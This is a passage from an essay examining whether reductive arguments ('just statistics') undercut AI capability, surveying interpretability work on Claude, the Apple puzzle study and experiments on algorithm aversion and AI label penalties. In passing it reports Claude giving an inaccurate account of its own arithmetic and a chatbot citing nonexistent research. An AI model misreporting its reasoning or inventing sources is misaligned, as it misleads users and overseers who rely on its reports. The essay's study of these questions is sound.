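Researchers can partly determine whether a model adds by looking answers up in a table or by using a method if they examine the model itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They built a simplified stand-in for the model out of "features", components that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They traced how the features influenced one another, then checked their account by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model.

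When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum at near 92, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. The final digit did come from a memorised table, as it does for most people who learned their sums at school. But the same table feature was active in text that contained no sum. When Claude predicted the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, it used the feature to add 36 to 1959 and got 1995. A system that had merely memorised "36 + 59 = 95" could not have done this. When asked how it had added the numbers, Claude described carrying the 1, which it had not done, so a model's own account of its reasoning is poor evidence for either side.

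The best-known result is that Claude can plan a rhyme before writing the line. Anthropic researchers gave it a line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that Claude didn't plan ahead, expecting it to write word by word and find a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected a word they chose at the line break, and 70% of the lines ended with it.

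TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* contrasted the finding that Claude plans words ahead when writing poems with the view that AI models are only sophisticated autocomplete. The finding refutes the idea that a system that outputs one word at a time can't prepare for a later one. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, and their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic also sells Claude, and outsiders can't examine the model's internals, so some distrust of the company as a source is reasonable.

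Other researchers have since looked for planning in open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with mixed results. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Altering a model's internal state at the end of the first line of a couplet could change both the rhyme of the second line and the words leading up to it, and the paper concluded that planning is universal. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found short-range planning in a model with 14 billion parameters, which completed "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it was preparing to write "accountant". But even large models seldom planned far ahead in couplets.

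In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of three families, but only one, Google's Gemma-3-27B, used it there. When they replaced that model's internal state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme, up to 63% of its lines switched to the new rhyme. The same replacement had almost no effect on the other models, because they kept relying on the last word of the first line. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried a similar replacement in models with under 3 billion parameters. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin called this "a boundary condition rather than a refutation" of Anthropic's result.

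Some of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Even if a model chose its rhyme only on reaching the last word, the choice would depend on how the first line ended, so changing that ending would change the rhyme without any plan. Maar and colleagues got better evidence from another test. They removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. It returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line was already leading toward that rhyme.

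The differences between the models matter more to the reductive argument than how many of them plan. All of them learned to predict the next word, yet they produce rhymes in different ways. We couldn't tell how a model produces rhymes just from knowing that it predicts words.

### A brain is just neurons firing

The reductive argument proves too much, because it would also show that people can't think. A brain is made of cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals, and no such signal can get a joke, so by the same reasoning people can't get jokes either. The mistake is to assume that a whole can't do what none of its parts can do. A brain can get a joke though no single neuron can, and an enormous number of multiplications in the right arrangement might likewise prove a theorem.

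Grzankowski and colleagues say that a debunking explanation can replace a mental one only if the two compete and the debunking one is better. We can explain why someone picks up an umbrella by describing their neurons or by saying that they think it will rain, and most people accept both explanations. Anyone who says that matrix multiplication rules out reasoning in a machine must either say that neurons rule out reasoning in people or explain why the two kinds of description compete only in machines. Some philosophers believe that a complete physical explanation of behaviour leaves nothing for thoughts to cause. That is a serious position, but it gives no reason to treat AI differently from people.

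The second condition is hard to meet because "it just multiplies matrices" is true whatever a model outputs, so nobody can use it to predict the output. It was as true of the model that failed nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems in early 2026 as of the one that solved most of them later that year, so it wouldn't help someone choose a model for research mathematics.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* goes further and argues that people are also predictors, because their brains predict what they will sense next. This relies on a contested theory of the brain, which the reply to the reductive argument doesn't need. The comparison with brains also doesn't show that AI has any particular ability. A toaster is just physics too, and it can't prove theorems, so we have to test a system to find out what it can do.

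### Searle grants the performance

The most famous argument that computers don't understand is compatible with their performing well. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the symbols in the rulebook, copies out the reply it prescribes, and passes it back. The answers are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. Yet the person doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

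Critics replied that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't, just as a brain understands what no neuron does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do everything in their head, and would still understand nothing. Philosophers haven't settled the dispute, but it has no bearing on AI's capabilities because Searle assumed that the answers were as good as a native speaker's. Someone who needed a letter in Chinese for the tax office could safely use the room to write it, so citing Searle as a reason to think AI can't write one contradicts his premise.

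Aaronson's main complaint about Justaism is that people confuse the question of what AI does with the question of what is going on inside it. When a commenter on his blog insisted that GPT only seems to interpret sentences, Aaronson replied that in that case "it won't change civilization, it'll only seem-to-change it". Most practical consequences of AI depend on what it does, but some important questions, such as whether a system can suffer, depend on what is going on inside. Grzankowski and colleagues think it reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires to language models in a thin sense, which requires only internal states that play the right role, but they are much more cautious about consciousness. A person could deny that models have beliefs and desires even in this thin sense without underrating what AI can do.

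### Stochastic parrots

In 2021, Bender, Gebru and two co-authors made a more substantial argument in the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". Grzankowski and colleagues quote them as arguing that a model's text isn't grounded in "communicative intent", or in any model of the world or of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. On this view, the reader supplies the meaning, as a parrot's owner may hear a greeting in a sound the bird has learned to make. This is a better argument than "just statistics" because Bender and her colleagues name something that people have and the model supposedly lacks, and explain why the model would lack it.

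The claim that a language model has no model of the world is easier to test than the claim about intent, and later evidence counts against it. Ma and Rui cite experiments on models that learned the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board, which researchers could alter to change the models' behaviour. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for Texas before it answers "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". These representations cover far less than a person knows about the world, but they do cover part of it. Grzankowski and colleagues add that developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which could well lead the models to represent what a reader wants.

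Even if the parrot argument were entirely right about meaning, the text could still be correct. The argument does give readers a good reason to check the text. When a colleague writes a confident paragraph about an experiment, we usually assume the experiment took place, but a model can write the same paragraph about an experiment that never happened.

In a 2026 objection to the term "artificial intelligence", Bender writes that the systems it covers are "all purpose-built" and that the shared name makes them look like one thing that can learn flexibly. Bender also separates three meanings of generalisation: working on new examples of the same kind, using one type of algorithm for many tasks, and learning as flexibly as a person does. A system can succeed at the first without coming near the last. These are good reasons not to treat a Go program's victory as evidence about chatbots. But "purpose-built"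 fits a language model much less well than it fits a program that predicts protein shapes, because people use the same language model to translate letters, write software and prove theorems.

### Predicting where a system will break

Critics have a stronger argument when they use their knowledge of a mechanism to predict particular failures. Language models were long notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". As Grzankowski and colleagues explain, a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has no direct access to its letters. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that models would struggle with spelling puzzles in general.

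Models can also make mistakes because they favor common text. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave the same answer to altered versions in which the mother died or the text stressed that the surgeon was a man. The smallest models that Hanna and Ameisen tested always chose "a" over "an", because "a" is much more common in English. Users can reasonably expect models to do worse on unusual variants of familiar problems, so it makes sense to test them on such variants before relying on them.

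These predictions differ from "it's just autocomplete, so it can't reason" because they could be proved wrong. They also stop applying when developers change the mechanism, for example by letting a model run a short program to count letters. *Against LLM Reductionism* makes a similar distinction. It accepts that there is some truth in calling models pattern matchers but objects to the further conclusions people add without argument, such as that models can only repeat what they have memorised.

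One odd failure also doesn't show that an ability is missing. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although in the Bible Noah built the Ark, and nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this error with the models' mistake about the surgeon, since in both cases a familiar answer comes too quickly.

### The Illusion of Thinking

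The most widely discussed evidence of a general weakness came from Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

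The team had each model attempt each puzzle size 25 times, with a limit of about 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As reasoning models approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left, and giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. The experiment measures performance under stated conditions and doesn't depend on any claim that a model is "just" something.

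Critics found problems with how the models were tested. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so failing them is not evidence of poor reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that when researchers asked for a short program to print the moves for a fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of the moves themselves, the models nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. These tests were preliminary, and the models may have remembered the program, which is a standard textbook exercise.

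The token limit explains some of the failures but not all. A complete list of moves for fifteen disks can't fit into 64,000 tokens, because that leaves fewer than two tokens per move. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* puts the sharp decline at about eight disks, where all 255 moves would fit easily. Most likely, these models could state the method but couldn't reliably carry it out for hundreds of steps without a tool. That weakness would matter a great deal to someone who wanted a model to work through a long checklist that way, but it doesn't make the models' reasoning an illusion. A person moving one disk a second would need nine hours to finish fifteen disks, and a mistake in the fourth hour wouldn't show that the person had never understood the puzzle.

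The models in the Apple study date from early 2025 or before. The best models now often complete week-long software tasks, so "reasoning models collapse on long tasks" is no longer a safe summary, though it was a fair worry at the time.

### Judging machines by human habits

The dispute over the Apple study depends on a distinction psychologists have long made between performance, which is how well someone does on a test, and competence, which is what they could do under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers readily suspect language models of passing tests without the underlying competence but hardly ever consider that models might fail despite having it.

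One form of this bias, called auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model's failure always shows it lacks the ability being tested. One study found that people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on harder sentences.

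The other form, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a method can't be general if it differs from the human one. Claude, for example, adds 36 and 59 in a way that no school teaches. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by whether it works on new cases, so an unfamiliar method of addition can pass, though a giant table of memorised sums fails.

An enthusiast could abuse this argument by blaming every failure on the test, so that explanation has to be testable too. As in the experiment with nested clauses, researchers can change only the condition that supposedly caused the failure and see whether the model succeeds. For practical purposes, we may not need to decide what a model's underlying competence is. The same model can write a program that solves fifteen disks and still make mistakes when it lists the moves for eight, and a buyer needs to know both.

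### When the argument serves a motive

As Kunda argued, someone who wants to dismiss a capability still needs a justification that sounds reasonable, and "it's only statistics" works very well. It sounds technical, it contains some truth, and nobody has to give it up, because it will be just as true of the next model. A programmer who dreads being replaced can use it to dismiss a bug fix today and a whole application next year.

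However, someone can find an argument convenient without believing it for that reason. Many people sincerely confuse performance with understanding, as Aaronson complains, and those who believe that chatbots look up their answers in a database have an honest reason to expect little of them. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers lean towards anthropocentric bias because they reasonably want to avoid the opposite mistake of seeing human qualities in machines too easily. Both they and Grzankowski and colleagues show that the reductive argument is weak, but people make weak arguments for many reasons, and neither group measured anyone's motives.

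One sign of motivated denial is selective use of the argument. An illustrator who dismisses image generators as "just maths" probably still trusts weather forecasts, which also come from calculation. Another sign is switching between claims about what a model can do and claims about what it understands. Suppose a programmer tells a manager that a model can't fix a certain bug, and the model fixes it. The programmer then says that the model doesn't really understand code, which may be true, and uses this to justify predicting that it won't be able to fix the next bug, even though the same prediction has just failed.

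Enthusiasts make the reverse inference, from impressive performance to a mind. Anthropic writes of Claude "thinking" of rhymes and put "thoughts" in the title of its article. A company that sells a model may benefit when readers take such words literally. The experiments show that certain internal states influence later words, but not that Claude experiences choosing a rhyme.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found, across 27 countries and in six further studies, that people who knew less about AI were typically more inclined to use it or have it used. This finding concerns willingness to use AI, so it does not show that learning how AI works leads people to dismiss its abilities. In one survey, 64% of respondents predicted that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more, and all 36 executives the researchers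 asked at an insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about it.

Tully and colleagues attribute the result to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program could predict whether a joke is funny may think it must have a sense of humour, and feel awe. Someone who knows about pattern matching can see how the program might make the prediction without one. In line with this explanation, the result reversed for tasks that people didn't associate with distinctively human qualities, and those who knew more were more receptive.

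In the studies, people who knew more about AI were less receptive to using it, but they generally rated it as more capable. A person can therefore stop seeing AI as magical and still believe that it works. The researchers measured people's knowledge instead of randomly assigning some of them to learn about AI, so the studies can't show that knowledge raised anyone's estimate of its capability. People who already thought AI was capable may have read more about it. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that people doubt AI's abilities mainly because they understand how it works.

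## Why people reject AI advice and mark down AI work

People often turn down an AI system's help, or think less of its work, without giving any argument about how it operates. Psychologists study these reactions with two standard designs. In an advice experiment, participants see how well a person and an algorithm do the same task, then choose whose answers to rely on. In a label experiment, everyone judges the same piece of work, but the researchers tell half the participants that a person made it and the other half that AI did. The label penalty is the drop in the average rating:

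$$\text{label penalty} = \text{mean rating with human label} - \text{mean rating with AI label}$$

Someone who turns down an algorithm's advice may still believe that the algorithm is the better forecaster, and someone who marks down a painting on learning that AI made it may still agree that the AI paints well. To tell whether participants in these experiments are denying what AI can do, we need to know what they believed about the AI as well as what they chose.

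### Losing confidence after a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, used that phrase for people's habit of choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Their algorithms were statistical models, much simpler than today's AI. The first of their five studies had 361 participants and went as follows:

1. Participants played an admissions officer at a business school who had to predict how well applicants would do. They learned that analysts had built a statistical model to make the same predictions from the same information.
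2. Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. Others saw the model's forecasts and errors, or saw both their own and the model's. A control group skipped this step.
3. Everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus for ten more applicants, at a dollar for every forecast that came close.

The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet those who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than those who hadn't, while seeing their own errors did not make people less likely to choose their own forecasts. The same thing happened when other participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task at which people made almost twice as much error as the model. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model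 do better. Dietvorst and colleagues compare these participants to a driver who shrugs off their own bad choice of route but loses confidence in a satnav that makes the same mistake.

Some of the lost confidence was justified, because people had expected far too much. In the largest study, researchers asked 1,036 participants how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right, and how many they would themselves.

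| Forecaster | Estimate from people who had seen no forecasts | Estimate from people who had seen both perform | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Participants | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

Someone who expected the model to get six in ten states exactly right, and then saw it get about one in ten, had good reason to think less of it. Even people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own still overestimated the model, and they overestimated themselves by a larger factor.

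Participants' beliefs did not always match their bets. Those who had seen both the model's performance and their own still thought the model was more likely to get a state exactly right. They put its typical error at 6.5 places and their own at 8.3. The true figures were about 4.4 and 8.3, so they underrated the model's advantage but still recognized it. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster bet on the human. People who bet this way may lose money, but they haven't denied that the model is good.

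Participants may also have had a reason to judge the model's errors more harshly. They thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If they were right, an error should count more against a model than against a person, because the person may not repeat it. But people showed little sign of such learning in the admissions task, where their average error was about 27 percentiles in both the practice and paid rounds.

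Participants were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was another participant's forecasts instead of their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whom an algorithm threatens to replace, though they caution against comparing separate experiments. Ordinary overconfidence could also explain the difference, because people who overrate their own forecasts will also prefer them to a stranger's.

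Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Some may think they can fix its worst mistakes, but since a slight change can't improve accuracy much, the finding suggests that people partly want some control over the result. They can want that even if they fully believe in the algorithm.

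### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had participants make an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise. Everyone got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged many people's guesses. The researchers then measured how far participants moved towards the advice:

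$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

In three tasks, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 pounds, and changes the guess to 153, they have moved halfway to the advice, so their weight on advice is 0.5.

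| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from "other people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgement, to predict the results of an experiment on whether people prefer human or algorithmic advice about romantic attraction. On average, the researchers wrongly expected participants to prefer the human advice. People who study judgement for a living apparently thought algorithm aversion was more general than it is.

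The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes, and the people in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies who hadn't seen the model perform also tended to choose it. The preference also depends on what the algorithm is compared with. In a later experiment, Logg and colleagues found that it weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Earlier research found that people move only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's estimate, though they would usually do best to move halfway. Someone who ignores an algorithm may therefore be overrating their own judgment, and might ignore a human adviser even more.

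It also weakened among people with expertise in forecasting. National security professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Pride in their expertise may be one reason. But they may instead have learned to trust their own judgement on questions where it was reliable, then kept doing so on a task where it wasn't. If they discount advice from people just as much, they aren't rejecting algorithms in particular.

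When people choose between a human and an algorithm without watching either perform, they seem to split about evenly. *In Praise of Computation* reports this from preliminary surveys across a range of settings. Many respondents moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, as we would expect if they had been unsure how good it was. Many others did not. Some of these may have been in denial, but a person who has moral reasons for wanting a human to decide would not move either, because the information has no bearing on those reasons.

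Qin and colleagues concluded in a 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* that people prefer AI when they see it as more capable than a human and think the task doesn't call for personal treatment. If either condition fails, people tend to prefer the human. A bank customer might let software look for fraudulent payments but want to discuss a late mortgage payment with a person, even if they believe software could handle both.

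The first of these conditions is a belief about capability, so people sometimes do prefer humans because they think AI is worse at the job. The wish for personal treatment is harder to classify. It can be a preference, as when a patient says "I want somebody to know me," or a claim about ability, as when a patient says "It can't take my other illnesses into account." Doctors could test the second claim by trying the system on patients with several illnesses.

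### Label penalties in art and writing

Many label experiments use art. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) summarises four by Millet and colleagues (2023), with 1,708 participants. People heard music or looked at paintings or posters, each labelled as made by a human or by AI. They felt less awe at the AI-labelled works and, in the experiments that measured it, rated them as less creative. In the largest experiment, with 800 participants, they were also less inclined to buy an AI-labelled poster when given a hypothetical choice. The bias was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. De Rooij's meta-analysis of nearly 200 effects also found a bias against AI in visual art.

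The link with belief in human uniqueness fits identity threat, but it would also appear without any threat. To be consistent, someone who thinks creativity requires a human mind must rate anything a machine made as less creative. They could still agree that a machine-made poster is as striking as any other. Knowing how a work was made can also change what a viewer admires in it. A viewer may be impressed that a painter spent months on a tiny detail, and unmoved when a machine produces the same detail in seconds, without being mistaken about what the machine can produce.

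Beauty is a better test than creativity because it depends less on who made the work. Nikolova and colleagues describe two small experiments by Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), with about 150 people in each, in which AI had made all the paintings. Participants rated the paintings as more beautiful, and worth more money, when the label named a human artist. Price can reasonably depend on the artist, but the difference in beauty ratings suggests that the label affected how people judged the image itself. However, the participants were judging pictures, and nobody asked them whether AI could make a beautiful one.

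People's stated opinions of AI work can also differ from their behavior. In a 2025 experiment by Abel and Johnson, 654 Americans read the same short story, written by GPT-4. Those who thought ChatGPT was the author rated it as less authentic, less creative and lower in literary merit than those who thought a person was. But they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to read the ending. If the label had made the story less enjoyable, they should have cared less about how it ended. Some of the low ratings may have been a way of expressing disapproval of AI writing.

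### Slogans for a health campaign

Nikolova and colleagues ran their own label experiment in early 2025, with nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Such samples are unusual in this field. Participants helped choose a slogan for a campaign to get people to drink more water. They rated three slogans, which the researchers attributed either to a marketing professional or to AI-powered marketing software, and could then suggest one themselves. The table shows how much the AI label changed the results in the two countries combined.

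| Outcome | Change with the AI label | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the slogans (1 to 5) | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Trust in the author's ability to write a good slogan (1 to 5) | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| Change in how meaningful the task seemed (7-point scale) | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Share who offered a slogan of their own | −3.4 percentage points | not given |

Quality ratings fell only slightly, but trust fell about four times as much. The trust question comes much closer to measuring beliefs about capability, because participants said how much they trusted the author to write something creative and persuasive. They therefore thought the AI's slogans were nearly as good as the professional's, but had much less faith that AI could write good ones.

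This gap might be a sign of denial, but a simpler explanation is that participants may have reported the opinions of marketers and software they already held. The slogans were mediocre, with average ratings of around 3 out of 5 even under the human label. Someone who thinks a professional wrote three mediocre slogans can assume the writer was having a bad day, since professionals have written plenty of better ones, but someone who thinks software wrote them has less reason to assume that it usually does better. A single set of slogans should hardly change either expectation.

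Only about a quarter of participants offered a slogan at all, so the drop in effort was about 13% of the average. It came mainly from the Dutch sample, where the label reduced the share offering a slogan by more than four percentage points. In the American sample the change was under one point and could easily have been chance, although the difference between the countries could have been chance too. Nikolova and colleagues point out that people may see less need for a human contribution when a machine has already done the creative part. Anyone who reasons this way accepts that the machine can do the work. Abel and Johnson found the opposite effect on effort, with participants in the AI group typing about 19% more words in a copying task. But only people who had chosen to work for the story's ending did that task, so the two measures of effort are hard to compare.

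### Grading an argument by its author

Label experiments can't show whether people with a low opinion of AI would judge its work unfairly without being told who made it. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*. They gave 129 students at a Chinese university two unlabelled texts on why children lack critical thinking skills, one by Baidu's chatbot Wenxin Yiyan and the other by a student. The chatbot's text was clearly structured but gave little reasoning and cited nonexistent research. The student's text was lively and full of familiar examples, but opinionated and weakly argued.

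About nine in ten participants guessed correctly which text was the AI's, so leaving off the labels did little to hide who wrote each one. Just over half rated the student's text higher for its logic, and about a quarter preferred the AI's. Both groups missed faults in the text they liked. Those who preferred the student's text mistook its smooth style for good reasoning, and some dismissed sound passages in the AI's as illogical. Those who preferred the AI's text praised its evidence, which was invented. One student wrote, "Oops, the first one was written by AI, but I prefer the first one." Cun and colleagues read this as inner conflict. The student was also admitting that a machine had done better, apparently against their own expectations.

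In a second study, just over 200 students rated the texts and then answered questions about AI writing. Their opinions of AI's logic predicted the gap between their two ratings better than their opinions of its style or creativity did. Cun and colleagues concluded that people's beliefs about whether machines can think shape how they perceive a machine's arguments.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The students gave their opinions of AI after reading the texts, so finding the AI's text illogical may have lowered their opinion of AI. The study also used only one pair of texts, so we can't tell whether the pattern would hold for others. The direction of the effect is unclear too. According to the discussion section, people who thought well of AI's logic favoured its text, but the published averages seem to show the reverse. Students who rated the AI's text higher gave AI's logic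 an average rating of 3.46, while those who rated the text lower gave it 3.76. Someone may have swapped the column labels, but until that is settled, the study is weak evidence that opinions of AI bias how people judge its arguments.

Some of the students in the first study had heard a 30-minute lecture on logical argument before they rated anything. They gave the AI's text about the same score as the other students did (3.46 against 3.56 out of 5) but scored the human text lower (3.78 against 4.20). Perhaps untrained readers overrated the human text more than they underrated the AI's. However, the researchers did not assign the lecture at random, and the students who didn't hear it were taking a different, higher-level course.

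### Overruling an accurate lie detector

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) measured both how people used an AI's advice and how good they thought it was. Each of the 373 participants read ten statements about events such as a car accident or a hospital stay, and half of the statements were lies. Beside each statement was a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector, on a scale from certainly a lie to certainly true, and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. There was no real AI, and the researchers generated the verdicts to be right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. They kept only participants who could recall the AI's accuracy afterwards.

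Loconte and colleagues measured performance as the probability of rating a randomly chosen true statement as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing would score 0.5. The accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, but participants who had its advice scored only 0.76, so they would have done better by copying its answers. With the inaccurate AI, participants scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

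Many participants also misjudged their own ability. On average, those with the accurate AI rated themselves slightly better than it, at 5.95 on a scale from 1 (the AI is better) to 10 (I am better). Earlier research has found that untrained people detect lies about as well as chance. Participants who rated themselves higher relative to the AI also tended to depart further from its verdicts, with a correlation of 0.34. This is among the clearest evidence in the field that people underrate a machine relative to themselves, although they may have done so by overrating themselves.

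Pride doesn't explain the results very well, however, because people resisted some verdicts more than others. When the accurate AI called a statement a lie, participants moved an average of 17 points towards the truthful end of a 100-point scale. When it called a statement true, they moved less than 3 points the other way. Someone defending their skill as a judge of character would have equal reason to overrule both verdicts. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest unless they have a good reason for suspicion, and that they know a false accusation can do harm. Both would make people reluctant to accept an accusation from even an accurate AI.

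The title's claim about confident verdicts also needs qualifying. Participants' answers were further from the AI's when it sounded more certain, but part of this probably comes from the scale. If the AI is almost certain that someone lied, a cautious person who agrees can still choose an answer 30 points milder, whereas a mild verdict leaves less room to do so. When the researchers measured the size of the departures regardless of direction, confidence made no significant difference for the accurate AI.

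Participants also had grounds to doubt the advertised 89% accuracy. Real programs that detect lies from text have varied widely in accuracy and often do worse on unfamiliar subjects. A participant who discounted the figure for that reason was sensible to do so, even though it was correct in this experiment. The experiment also didn't pay participants for accuracy, so we don't know how many would have followed the AI if a wrong answer had cost them money.

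### Wanting a human to check

Preferring humans is not the same as denying AI's abilities, and polls about medicine show this most clearly. When Quinnipiac University told Americans to assume that AI reads medical scans more accurately than a human, only 3% wanted to rely on AI alone, and 81% wanted a combination of AI and a human. Respondents could accept the premise and still want both, though a computer scientist at the university took the result as a sign that the public doesn't trust AI.

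Using both an AI and a doctor can be the best way to avoid missing a disease. Suppose an AI misses 5 cancers in 100, a radiologist misses 10, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the hospital follows up whenever either one flags a scan, together they will miss only one cancer in 200, though they will raise more false alarms. But if the radiologist can overrule the AI, the result may be worse than the AI's alone, as it was with the lie detector. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that adding AI tends to help where people were better than the machine, but that the combination tends to do worse than the AI alone where the machine was better. So people who expect human review to improve every result may be wrong about what the reviewer adds.

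Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) asked 3,488 adults about particular tasks for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, a Pew Research Center report from October. Of these adults, 78% were open to AI translating for a patient, including 26% who would let it work without review. Only 5% would let it decide insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in those decisions. People may worry about whose interests the software would serve, or want somebody they can appeal to when it refuses a claim. They probably don't think insurance claims are harder for a computer than translation.

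The same survey found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used in their own healthcare for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. But only 36% expected such use to make patients' health worse, while 37% expected it to make it better and 26% expected little difference. Some people must therefore be uncomfortable with AI even though they don't expect it to harm patients' health. About half thought it would damage the relationship between patients and doctors, which is a reason for discomfort unrelated to diagnostic skill.

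Beliefs about how AI will affect patients' health are closer to beliefs about capability, and among young adults they have become more pessimistic even as AI has become far more capable. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to make health outcomes worse rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, the share who expected better outcomes rose by eight points to 42%. Health outcomes depend on how hospitals and insurers use AI as well as on its ability, so the young adults' answers don't necessarily mean they have failed to notice its progress. A 25-year-old could think that AI diagnoses illness very well and still expect a hospital to use it as an excuse to employ too few doctors.

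### Which designs can detect denial

Evidence of motivated denial has to include a measure of what people believe a machine can do, in a case where the researchers know what it can do. The estimates of the model's error in Dietvorst and colleagues' study meet this requirement, as does the comparison between the participant and the AI in Loconte and colleagues'. The trust question in the slogan experiment comes close, but the researchers had no independent measure of how well the software could write. In all three studies, people gave the machine less credit than they gave a human, or less than its performance justified. Bets on one's own forecasts, a lack of awe at a painting, and a preference for a human doctor don't measure what people believe a machine can do.

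None of these experiments varied how unwelcome the machine's success would be, so they can't show that a motive was responsible. Dietvorst and colleagues' design would need only small changes to test this. A random half of the participants would first read that people in their profession admire skill at such forecasts above all else, which would raise the stakes for their pride without giving them any information about the model. All the participants would then watch the same forecasts and estimate the typical error of the model and of another participant, with a bonus for accuracy. If the first half overestimated the model's errors by more than the second half did, but judged the other participant just as accurately, the difference would be an estimate of how much pride had distorted their view of the model.

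## Jobs, professional standing and group loyalty

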